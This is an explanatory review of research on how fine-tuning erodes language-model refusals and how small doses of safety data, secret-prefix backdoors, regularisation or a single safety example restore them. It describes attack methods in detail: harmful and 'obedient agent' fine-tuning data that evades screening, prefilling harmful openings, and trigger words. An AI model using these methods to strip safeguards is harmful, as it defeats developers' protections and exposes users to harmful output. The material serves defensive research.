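# Restoring Safety Training with Small Amounts of Safety Data in Language Models of Different Sizes

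## How fine-tuning removes refusals, and what counts as restoring them

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model will answer many dangerous requests, so the developers then give it safety training. This usually combines supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate written answers, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model produces its own answers and training reinforces the ones people prefer. The most visible result is refusal, such as when the model declines to explain how to break into a house.

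Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller dataset, usually to teach it a task such as writing database queries or summarising conversations. It can also weaken the model's refusals, sometimes unintentionally. Realignment is any procedure meant to restore them. Several research groups report that restoring refusals takes little data, and *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports doing it with a single example.

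A fine-tuning example consists of a prompt and the answer the trainer wants. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the wanted answers more probable; formally, it minimises the sum of −log p(answer | prompt) over all the examples. This sum does not measure refusals, so if the adjustments also change the weights that produce them, the objective does not penalise the lost refusals. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources, freezes the weights and trains small low-rank additions to them.

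Companies sell fine-tuning as a service. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defences, describes the usual arrangement, in which the provider does the safety training once, then runs a light second round of training on whatever file a customer uploads. The provider does not repeat the RLHF, so it relies on the refusals surviving. According to *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), providers do not redo the safety training for each customer because it would cost too much and might make the model worse at the customer's task. A repair that needed only a handful of examples would avoid the first problem and perhaps the second.

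### How little it takes to break a refusal

The basic finding that fine-tuning can remove refusals comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). Its test set, HEx-PHI, has 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers scoring 5. Later papers often reuse HEx-PHI.

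They then fine-tuned two models on ten harmful examples (harmful requests paired with answers that comply), making five passes through the data. The harmfulness rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Fine-tuning the Llama model took five weight updates, and the GPT-3.5 job cost less than 20 cents. Screening the uploads for harmful text would not have been enough, because another set of ten examples contained nothing toxic but trained the models to present themselves as an "absolutely obedient agent". Ten passes through that set raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%.

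Harmless data did less damage. After one pass through Alpaca, a general-purpose set of instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.3% to 16.1%. Those models are now history, but the effect is not confined to them. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two somewhat newer models on Alpaca data and measured the percentage of HEx-PHI requests that each answered harmfully:

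| Model | Before | 100 examples, full fine-tuning | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, full fine-tuning | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |

The collapse in refusals after full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, shown in the second column of results, is partly due to aggressive training settings. The run made five passes at two and a half times the learning rate that Qi, Zeng and colleagues had used for harmless data. It also lowered the Llama model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 68.6 to 55.0, a drop that would probably lead a developer to discard the model. LoRA on the same 100 examples left both MMLU and refusals almost unchanged. But aggressive settings don't fully explain the loss of refusals, because LoRA on 5,000 examples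 lowered the Llama model's MMLU score by only about three points and still raised its harmful answers to 44.8%.

The content of harmless data matters too. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that refusals erode more when the fine-tuning data resembles the original safety training data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews earlier work that attributes the erosion to examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats. Careful selection gives only partial protection. Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their effect on the weights resembled that of harmful data. After they trained on the 100 least similar examples, more than half of the harmful requests still got harmful answers.

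### Safety training a few tokens deep

The best-known explanation of this fragility is shallow alignment, meaning safety training that changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its answer (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*).

Refusals are formulaic. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests in HEx-PHI. The base version of that model, which had had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When researchers forced its answers to begin with "I cannot", the rate fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. The base model had learned from ordinary text that people who apologise for not doing something seldom go on to do it. Safety training can therefore produce most of a model's visible safety just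 by making such openings likely.

Does it in fact work that way? The researchers compared safety-trained and base models token by token over a set of harmful answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The two versions differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. A little arithmetic shows why so small a change passes a safety test. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

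P(harmful answer) = P(its first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

If training reduces the first factor to zero, the product is zero, even if the second factor is still 1. But anyone who can supply the opening of the answer bypasses the first factor. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when given the first forty.

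Ordinary training methods do little to teach the model anything deeper than opening with a refusal. People who write example answers do not start with harmful content, such as bomb-making instructions, and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model gets feedback on its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that training could penalise.

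Fine-tuning on harmful examples mostly affects the same few tokens. When Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 such examples, the largest gradients (which determine how far each weight moves) came from the first tokens of the answers. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. To test the role of these tokens directly, they changed the training objective to penalise changes in the model's predictions for the first five tokens far more heavily than for later ones. After fine-tuning on similar harmful data, the model gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary objective.

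This suggests why refusals might be as easy to restore as to remove. If a safe model and an unsafe one differ mostly in how likely they are to begin a response with "I cannot", a few harmful examples can remove the difference and a few safety examples can restore it. Guo and colleagues looked for evidence of this in a model that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples had damaged. They used the logit lens, a technique that translates the activity of a model's intermediate layers into scores for output words. The scores of refusal words still rose through the later layers, as they had before the damage, but the scores of compliant words now rose higher. On this evidence, fine-tuning had overridden the refusal signal without removing it.

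Two other arguments in their paper are weaker. Copying the final layer's activity from the original model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusal words, but that activity directly determines the choice of the next token, so copying it was almost certain to restore the preference. They also found that forcing a damaged model to begin with a phrase like "I'm sorry" cut its rate of harmful answers from 85.7% to 34.9%, and inferred that its knowledge of safety had survived. This is weak evidence, because the same method works on base models that never had any safety training.

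The idea that alignment is shallow is now almost generally accepted. *ShallowDefend* (2026), for example, treats it as a known property of current models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, accepts that the evidence fits the hypothesis in selected models, but points out that finding refusal in a few components does not show that safety as a whole is an added filter. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the shallowness to how models keep each new token consistent with those before it, and argues that this creates weaknesses beyond the opening words. The experiments above also used open models of seven or eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

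### Three kinds of repair

One approach is to mix safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals or other safe answers, into the fine-tuning data. The model is then trained to respond safely while it learns the task. This is prevention rather than restoration, because the model need not lose its refusals first. Only whoever runs the fine-tuning can use this approach.

Training on safety examples afterwards means fine-tuning the damaged model a second time. This can be done without knowing what caused the damage. However, the second round of training can weaken the model's performance on the new task, just as the first round weakened its refusals.

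Weight editing repairs a model without extra training, using the original model as the source of the repair. For example, *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) identifies the direction in the original model's internal activity that is associated with refusing, and writes it into the damaged model's weight matrices. Such methods need access to the weights, which customers of closed services do not have. Huang and colleagues classify defences by timing, so they group weight editing with other repairs made after fine-tuning. It makes more sense to treat editing separately when asking how much safety data a repair needs, because editing may use harmful prompts to locate or check a change without training on them.

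### Measuring a repair

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully. A lower ASR means a safer model. A second model, called the judge, classifies the answers as harmful or not. Despite the name, many studies use no attack during testing and give the model the harmful requests unmodified.

ASR depends a good deal on the judge. Zhang and colleagues report an ASR of 1.5% on HEx-PHI for the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while Guo and colleagues report 6.2% for the same model and test. Zhang and colleagues used a classifier from the HarmBench project as the judge, Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, and their prompts may also have differed. A gap of a few points between two papers may therefore not reflect any difference in safety. Comparing the original, damaged and repaired models within one study is more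 reliable.

The recovery fraction makes that comparison. It is the share of the rise in ASR that a repair reverses:

recovery fraction = (damaged ASR − repaired ASR) / (damaged ASR − original ASR)

In a hypothetical case, fine-tuning raises a model's ASR from 5% to 80%, and a repair lowers it to 20%. The repair reversed 60 of the 75 percentage points of damage, so the fraction is 60/75, or 0.8. This is a good repair in one sense, but the repaired model still answers four times as many harmful requests as the original did, so the fraction should be reported with the final ASR.

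The fraction can also exceed 1. If the repair had brought the ASR down to 0%, the fraction would have been 80/75, or about 1.07. The repaired model would then refuse more than the original, which may be an improvement or may mean that it now refuses too much. When the damage is small, the fraction is mostly noise. In one experiment by Qi, Panda and colleagues, fine-tuning on school mathematics problems raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR from 1.5% to 3.3%, a difference of about six requests out of 330. A repair that happened to change the answers to three of them would score 0.5.

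### What "recovered" can mean

When a paper says that a model's safety has recovered, it usually means that the model's ASR on a test set has returned to about where it started. ASR doesn't measure usefulness, since a model that refused every request would have an ASR of zero. Huang and colleagues therefore require a defence to keep harmfulness low and maintain performance on the customer's task. Even together, these two criteria can miss over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process (a running program). A test of database queries or school mathematics contains few harmless requests that sound harmful, so a model could keep its full score on the task while refusing such requests elsewhere. Benchmarks for over-refusal include XSTest and OR-Bench, which *How Semantically Stable Are LLM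 Refusals?* (2025) reviews.

An ASR measures a model's answers to particular requests in a particular wording, so it doesn't establish whether the refusals will last. The same study notes that rewording a request without changing its meaning can flip a model from accepting it to refusing it. In a worse case, Qi, Zeng and colleagues deliberately trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that answered only 4.2% of the plain test requests harmfully, but 63.3% when three trigger words followed each request.

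Further training can also weaken refusals, and a low ASR beforehand is a poor guide to whether it will. Guo and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training on 256 examples, which lowered its ASR from 6.2% to 0%. They then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples, and its ASR rose to 85.7%, about ten points higher than that of the model without extra safety training after the same fine-tuning.

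## Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data

Mixing safety examples into a customer's file adds little to the cost of fine-tuning if a few examples are enough. The best evidence that a few are enough comes from models that had never learned to refuse, so it may not apply to models that already refuse and could lose that behavior in fine-tuning.

### Teaching a model to refuse for the first time

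In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca. They used LoRA to fine-tune the base models LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on each mixture. The safety examples began as questions that hired workers had put to a chatbot to provoke harmful answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo turned the questions into instructions, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. It also wrote safe answers to the instructions, most of which were refusals.

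When fine-tuned without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples (0.5% of the training set), and the researchers judged 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8%) enough to reduce it substantially. They mostly measured harm by average scores from a classifier they had trained and from OpenAI's moderation tool, so their results can't be compared directly with the attack success rates in later studies.

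The safety examples did not seem to reduce the models' abilities. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, LLaMA 7B scored 77.2 with no safety examples and 77.1 with 2,000, and scores on two other benchmarks changed just as little. But the model trained with 2,000 safety examples refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts from XSTest, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?". Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Models trained on safety examples worded as the original questions also complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the rewritten versions.

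LLaMA 13B followed much the same pattern as LLaMA 7B. This is not evidence that models of every size need the same amount of safety data, and Bianchi and colleagues say they did not study how this amount changes with model size.

All three models lacked safety training, so the experiment shows how little data is needed to teach refusal rather than to restore it. Restoring refusal might be easier if fine-tuning only overrides a refusal signal that is still there. Preserving it during harmful fine-tuning might be harder, because the other examples, unlike most of Alpaca, would train the model to comply with the same requests that the safety examples train it to refuse.

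### Protecting a model that already refuses

Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested the same safety examples on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had been through RLHF. They mixed the examples into three of the datasets that had led the model to comply with harmful requests: 100 harmful examples, the ten "absolutely obedient agent" examples, and Alpaca. The table shows harmfulness rates on HEx-PHI in percent, with the number of safety examples in brackets.

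| Fine-tuning data | Original model | No safety examples | Low dose | Middle dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 | 91.8 | 72.1 (10) | 26.4 (50) | 23.0 (100) |
| 10 obedient-agent examples | 0 | 87.3 | 43.3 (3) | 40.0 (5) | 13.0 (10) |
| Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 | 21.8 (250) | 19.7 (500) | 22.1 (1,000) |

Mixing in safety examples made the model safer at every amount tested, but never as safe as it was before fine-tuning. With as many safety examples as harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave the worst kind of answer to 23.0% of the requests, almost 13 times its original rate. The recovery fraction, which here is the share of the damage that mixing avoided, was 0.76 for the harmful examples and 0.85 for the obedient-agent examples at the largest amount of safety data.

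The Alpaca results are unusual because Alpaca did the least damage, yet even the best dose of safety examples prevented less than half of it (0.46). Using 1,000 safety examples did slightly worse than using 500, but the difference is about eight requests out of 330 and may be noise. Dilution is one possible reason for the weak effect. Alpaca has more than 20,000 examples, so if the run used all of them, even 1,000 safety examples made up less than 5% of the mixture.

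Qi, Zeng and colleagues expected some harm to remain because the original model had learned to refuse through RLHF, while the mixture only trained it to imitate written refusals. They doubted that imitation could work as well. That can't be the whole explanation, because another group used imitation alone, with 11 safety examples, to bring a different model very close to its original ASR.

### Marking the safety examples with a secret prefix

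Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, borrowed a technique from attackers. In a backdoor attack, someone slips a few examples containing an unusual trigger into a large training set, and the model learns to behave differently whenever the trigger appears. Their method, BackdoorAlign for short, uses the trigger to switch on refusals:

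1. The provider generates a string of 150 random tokens and keeps it secret.
2. It puts this string in front of the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) in each of its safety examples. The customer's examples stay as they are.
3. It fine-tunes the model on both sets together.
4. When the model is in use, the provider silently adds the string to every conversation.

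In symbols, with s for the system prompt, u for the user's request, a for the answer and z for the secret string, training minimises

Σ over customer examples of −log p(a | s, u) + Σ over safety examples of −log p(a | z + s, u)

The second sum differs from ordinary mixing only in the prefix z. Without z, the two sums conflict, because a hundred harmful examples train the model to comply with a certain kind of request while 11 safety examples train it to refuse the same kind under the same system prompt. With z, the model can fit both sets of examples by complying when the prefix is absent and refusing when it is present.

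Each of the 11 safety examples covered one HEx-PHI category. Wang and colleagues tested the models on 275 other HEx-PHI requests and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. The table shows the resulting ASRs in percent.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Original model | No safety examples | 11 plain safety examples | 11 with the secret prefix |
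|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 harmful | 5.5 | 75.6 | 60.0 | 14.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 100 harmful | 3.3 | 94.9 | 34.9 | 3.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 100 harmful and 1,000 dialogue summaries | 3.3 | 72.0 | 22.6 | 10.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 100 harmful and 1,000 database queries | 3.3 | 55.6 | 14.6 | 6.9 |

Matching refusal phrases is a crude test because an answer can apologise and then comply, but the methods ranked in the same order when GPT-4 scored harmfulness. The prefix reduced task performance only slightly. The score for writing database queries was 0.91 with the prefix, 0.92 with plain mixing and 0.95 with no safety examples.

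Two checks support the idea that the BackdoorAlign model had learned to link the string with refusing. Adding the string to conversations with the plainly mixed Llama model barely changed its ASR (from 34.9% to 33.1%), so the random tokens do not produce refusals by themselves. Leaving the string out with the BackdoorAlign model raised its ASR from 3.6% to 26.2%. Much of the protection therefore exists only while the provider adds the string, which suits a closed service but would do little for a model whose weights people can download and run without it.

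Wang and colleagues also tried the method on files with no harmful examples, adding 55 safety examples to the 1,000 dialogue summaries or database queries. In both cases the ASR was 0.7% (two of the 275 requests), lower than the original model's 3.3%. They tested the model on the customer's task and general knowledge but did not measure over-refusal, so it is unclear whether the model had become safer or just more likely to refuse any request.

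### Alternating between safety data and user data

*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trains in repeating cycles with separate phases, first on safety examples and then on the customer's examples. By default, it takes 100 steps on safety examples for every 900 on the customer's.

Alternating is not much use by itself. On a file in which 10% of the examples were harmful, ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B led to an ASR of 51.6%. Alternating 500 steps of each kind lowered it to 46.0%, and the cheaper split of 100 and 900 only lowered it to 48.4%. Huang and colleagues noticed that the weights moved a long way in each stage, and suspected that each stage was undoing the work of the one before. They therefore added a proximal term, a penalty on distance from the point where the previous stage ended:

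Safety stage: minimise f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w_task‖²

Task stage: minimise h(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w_safety‖²

Here w is the model's weights, and f and h are the ordinary training losses on the safety data and the customer's data. The weights at the end of the last task stage and the last safety stage are w_task and w_safety. The constant ρ sets the strength of the penalty. When ρ is zero, the method simply alternates between task and safety stages. When ρ is very large, the weights can hardly move, so the model stays safe but fails to learn the task.

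The averages below cover five files of 5,000 examples each. Harmful examples made up between 0% and 30% of each file, and the rest came from a sentiment classification task for sentences.

| Method | ASR (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.3 | 95.3 |
| Mixing in 1,000 safety examples | 43.3 | 95.3 |
| Alternating, without the penalty | 46.1 | 95.2 |
| Penalty, without safety data | 32.5 | 87.0 |
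| Alternating with the penalty (Lisa) | 39.6 | 94.8 |

In the fourth row, the penalty without safety data lowered the ASR further than Lisa did with it, but reduced accuracy by eight points. So most of Lisa's advantage over plain alternation probably comes from holding the weights near a safer starting point, while the alternation lets the model learn the task. The trade-off is less favourable on harder tasks. On school mathematics, Lisa reduced Llama-2-7B's ASR to 36.8%, compared with 48.9% for mixing, but the model solved 17.9% of the problems, compared with 21.5% for mixing.

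Lisa is also not a small-data method, as it uses 10,000 safety examples. Its ASRs look high because Huang and colleagues started from a base model and gave it fairly weak safety training. The model had an ASR of 34.6% even after ordinary fine-tuning on data with no harmful examples.

*Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) later tested adaptive regularisation, which also limits how far fine-tuning can shift a model's behaviour, on Alpaca data containing 1% to 9% harmful examples. With this method, attack success rates on HEx-PHI stayed between 1% and 9% for all five models tested, while ordinary fine-tuning gave high rates at every proportion of harmful examples.

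### Choosing the examples

If a provider uses only a few safety examples, it matters which ones it picks. Wang and colleagues got an attack success rate (ASR) of 3.6% with 11 examples, one from each harm category. The ASR was 7.6% with 11 random examples from the same pool and 20.7% with 11 requests written by a language model.

*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) turns this into a rule that picks examples with clear refusals and spreads them over the categories of harm. After fine-tuning, the model's harmfulness score was 2.37 with no safety data, 1.48 with 150 random safety examples, and 1.19 with 150 chosen by the rule. Three quarters of the improvement therefore came from having safety examples at all, and the rest came from choosing them by the rule.

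*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports a much larger reduction in safety data for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Training on 700 examples chosen by its selection method made the models about as safe as training on the full set of 40,000. Selecting by keywords took 21,566 examples to reach that level, and selecting with a language model took 5,616. This was dedicated safety training, though. In a mixture, training on the customer's task could weaken the effect of the safety examples, so 700 may be too few.

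Adding poor safety data can be worse than adding none. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety examples in mathematics data for three models of seven or eight billion parameters. A small number of examples from the Aegis collection cut the ASR significantly, but adding more sometimes raised it again. With examples from the BeaverTails collection, safety got worse as their share grew, perhaps because some of the supposedly safe answers were unsafe. The Lisa experiments also used safety data from BeaverTails, which may partly explain why mixing looked so weak there.

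It is less clear how closely the safety examples should resemble the customer's data. *SPARD* (2026) argues that relevant examples correct the model more strongly, but that the model overfits when the examples are very similar to one another. It therefore selects examples for both relevance and variety.

The choice of examples also affects over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares three kinds of safe answer: a bare refusal, an explanation of why the request is a problem, and both together. Models trained on explanations alone refused fewer harmless requests, and this held for safety sets of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 examples. So formulaic refusals, and not just the number of safety examples, may partly explain the over-refusal that Bianchi and colleagues saw at 2,000 examples.

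Another remedy is to add the harmless lookalikes that Bianchi and colleagues thought were missing. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) paired each harmful training prompt with a harmless one written in the style of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals). This lowered an eight-billion-parameter model's refusal rate from 32–36% to 14–17% on ordinary harmless prompts, and from 74–84% to 30–51% on harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. But the attack success rate on a set of jailbreaks rose from 2.1% to 5.1% when the harmful training prompts were the hardest ones for the model, and from 3.1% to 7.9% when they were chosen at random.

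### Does the count matter, or the share?

A hundred safety examples are 50% of a 200-example training set and 2% of a 5,000-example one. One pass through either set uses each safety example once, so the total push towards refusing is roughly the same, but the larger set includes far more training on other examples. If each weight update uses ten examples, an average update on the small set includes five safety examples. On the large set, fewer than one update in five includes any. To keep a 50% share alongside 4,900 task examples, the provider would need 4,900 safety examples. A 10% share would take about 540.

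A larger fine-tuning file needs more safety examples if each task example weakens refusals a little, because 4,900 task examples would then do more damage than 100. If task examples don't affect refusals, only the number of safety examples should matter.

Most dose experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because they change the number and share of safety examples together. Bianchi and colleagues added safety examples to a fixed set of other data, as did Qi, Zeng and colleagues. *GR-SAP* (2026), which has models generate their own safety examples, instead fixes the total and replaces part of the task data. It reports that a 10% share is enough to retain safety, but this result doesn't show whether a dataset ten times as large would need ten times as many safety examples. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) finds that two seven-billion-parameter models become safer but gradually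 less useful as the proportion of safety data rises, with no meaningful further gain in safety at very high proportions.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) comes closest to a direct test. It kept the safety data at 4,000 examples and added between 4,000 and 20,000 general ones, which lowered the safety share from 50% to 17%. The gain in safety shrank as the general data grew. The jailbreak-style experiment above points the same way. Its harmful prompts stayed the same while added harmless prompts halved their share, and the ASR rose by three to five points in the larger model. But those harmless prompts were designed to counteract refusing, so they were not neutral filler.

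Two older experiments suggest that diluting safety examples with ordinary task data does less harm than the drop in their share of the file would suggest. In Wang and colleagues' plain mixtures, 11 safety examples made up 10% of the file when the rest was harmful, and about 1% after 1,000 task examples were added (assuming that they kept the same 11). The fraction of the damage avoided was 0.65 in the undiluted file, 0.72 when the added task examples were dialogue summaries and 0.78 when they were database queries. When Huang and colleagues mixed 1,000 safety examples into customer files of 2,000 to 5,000 examples, the ASR stayed at about 44%, although the safety share fell from 33% to 17%.

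In the Lisa experiments, the ASR depended on the other examples in the file. Each mixture had 1,000 safety examples and 5,000 others, so the number and share of safety examples were fixed. The ASR after mixing was 33.8% when none of the others were harmful, 43.9% when a tenth were, and 49.3% when three tenths were. The GPT-3.5 Turbo results are consistent with this. Ten safety examples lowered the harmfulness rate to 13.0% when mixed with ten obedient-agent examples, but only to 72.1% when mixed with 100 harmful ones.

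Together, the results suggest that neither number is a sufficient guide. Safety examples seem to counteract mainly the examples that weaken refusals, and a file of any length can contain few or many of these. Some of them may look harmless. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) started with 1,000 benign examples selected because they weaken refusals, then added growing amounts of dialogue summaries or mathematics. This ordinary data only partly reversed the damage. Yet when the total was fixed at 1,000 examples, a small share of the damaging ones had little or no stable effect. A provider that cannot identify such examples in customers' files still has reason to add more safety data to larger files, as a precaution.

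Over-refusal may also depend on the share of general data, though the best evidence is inconsistent. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter Brazilian-Portuguese model trained with many more refusal examples than before but no additional general data. The general share fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Six versions were then trained with the same 1,539 refusal examples and general shares from 10% to 60%. Over-refusal was 9.2% at both ends of that range and reached 21.2% in between, rather than falling steadily as it should have if the share controlled it.

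## Repairing a damaged model with one safety example

Safety examples mixed into a customer's file compete with the examples that weaken refusals. Training on safety examples afterwards avoids this competition because the second round contains only safety examples. However, that round doesn't reinforce the customer's task, so the repair could make the model worse at it.

In a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Zhang and colleagues claim that fine-tuning a damaged model on a single safety example fully restores its refusals without harming its task performance, regardless of the model's size or the number of harmful examples that damaged it. The example pairs the question "How can I bypass system security checks?" with the answer "Sorry, I can't help you. Please follow security guidelines." The repair is ordinary fine-tuning on this pair for ten passes at a learning rate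 of 2 × 10⁻⁵, with one weight update per pass. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, this took 0.02 GPU-hours, or a little over a minute.

### Choosing the example

Zhang and colleagues chose the example from 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal written by Llama-2-7B-Chat. The instructions covered 11 categories, and none appeared in the test sets. The researchers treated the choice as a bi-level optimisation problem, in which one optimisation problem is nested inside another.

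The inner problem is the repair itself. It starts from the damaged model and minimises −log p(refusal | request) on the chosen example. The outer problem is to find the example that produces the best repaired model:

minimise D(original ‖ repaired) on harmful requests + D(damaged ‖ repaired) on task requests

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term is small if the repaired model responds to harmful requests as the original model did. The second is small if the repaired model responds to task requests as the damaged model does. The damaged model is the right reference for the second term because, unlike the original, it has learned the task.

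The full formula also includes a penalty, λ‖w‖², where w is a list with a 1 for each chosen candidate and a 0 for every other. When the number of chosen examples is fixed, this penalty is the same for every choice, so it doesn't affect which examples are chosen. It matters only if the search lets the entries of w take values between 0 and 1, as methods of this type often do to avoid testing candidates one at a time. Testing all 256 candidates would have been practical, though. At 0.02 GPU-hours per repair, it would take about five GPU-hours plus the time to score the results.

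Selecting the single example required a pool of 256 candidates, a set of harmful requests, some task data and a copy of the original model. A provider who had to repeat the selection for every customer would need all of these, and would also have to know which of the customer's examples were harmful. But Zhang and colleagues used the same safety example in all their main repairs of open models, which came from three different developers. A provider could therefore skip the selection and repair a model by training it on that one example.

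### Results on open models and GPT-4.1

The main experiment damaged three models with 100 harmful examples each and then repaired them. The ASRs below are percentages of the 330 HEx-PHI requests, and the last column gives the recovery fraction defined earlier.

| Model | Original | Damaged | Repaired | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 | 1.02 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 | 1.10 |
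| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 | 1.02 |

For Llama, the fraction is (95.5 − 0.0) / (95.5 − 1.5), or 1.02. All three fractions are above 1, so every repaired model answered fewer harmful requests than its original version. Mistral has the highest fraction but the highest final ASR. It still answered about 54 of the 330 requests harmfully because the original model was not very safe.

Damaging the models with 1,000 harmful examples instead of 100 made little difference to the repair. With 1,000, the repaired ASRs were 0.0% for Llama, 17.0% for Mistral and 10.6% for Qwen. Zhang and colleagues also report repairing Llama-2 models with up to 70 billion parameters, and models trained to respond to a hidden trigger.

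They then tried to make the repair fail. In one attack, the attacker knew the repair example and put the same question into the training file with a harmful answer. This left the repaired ASRs almost unchanged, at 0.0%, 16.4% and 10.3%. In another attack, the harmful examples began with a refusal and then answered the request anyway. The repair still lowered the ASR from 96.4% to 0.0% for Llama, and from 100% to 19.2% and 11.0% for Mistral and Qwen. This suggests that the repair does more than make the model likelier to open with "Sorry", since the damaged model already opened with a refusal. The repair example may also train the model to stop after a short refusal.

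The same pair repaired models that harmless data had damaged. Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries had raised the ASR, and the repair reduced it from 30.9% to 0.0% for Llama, from 45.2% to 18.5% for Mistral and from 33.9% to 10.3% for Qwen. Scores for summarising, writing database queries and solving school mathematics problems fell by at most 0.3 points after a repair, even when the task data also contained harmful examples.

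Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on database queries raised its attack success rate (ASR) from 0.0% to 15.4%. Zhang and colleagues then compared their one-example repair with earlier defences. Their repair brought the ASR back to 0.0%, while BackdoorAlign left it at 6.9% and Lisa at 12.0%. STAR-DSS, which adjusts the training signal token by token, also reached 0.0% but added 2.45 GPU-hours. These comparisons probably overstate the new method's advantage somewhat. Wang and colleagues reported an ASR of 0.7% for BackdoorAlign on a similar task, although they used a different measure and may have trained on different amounts of data.

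Zhang and colleagues repaired GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, with ten examples rather than one because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten. They did not specify whether these were different examples or copies of one. Fine-tuning on database queries had raised the ASR from 0.0% to 12.4%, and the repair returned it to 0.0%, a recovery fraction of 1. The score for database queries fell from 100.0 to 99.8, and the MMLU score was almost unchanged. When the model had instead been damaged with 100 harmful examples, the repair reduced the ASR from 96.4% to 0.0%.

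### How much the choice matters

Zhang and colleagues repeated the repair on a Llama-2-7B-Chat model damaged by 100 harmful examples, using a different safety example each time. Three of the examples were general, such as "How can I cause damage?" paired with a one-sentence refusal. Each of the others came from one category of harm.

| Subject of the safety example | ASR after repair (%) |
|---|---|
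| No repair | 95.2 |
| General (three examples) | 0.0, 0.0, 0.3 |
| Illegal activity | 0.6 |
| Privacy violation | 1.2 |
| Fraud or deception | 3.0 |
| Child abuse content | 3.3 |
| Physical harm | 3.3 |
| Political campaigning | 5.8 |
| Adult content | 8.2 |
| Hate, harassment or violence | 12.4 |
| Economic harm | 12.4 |
| Tailored financial advice | 15.2 |
| Malware | 16.4 |

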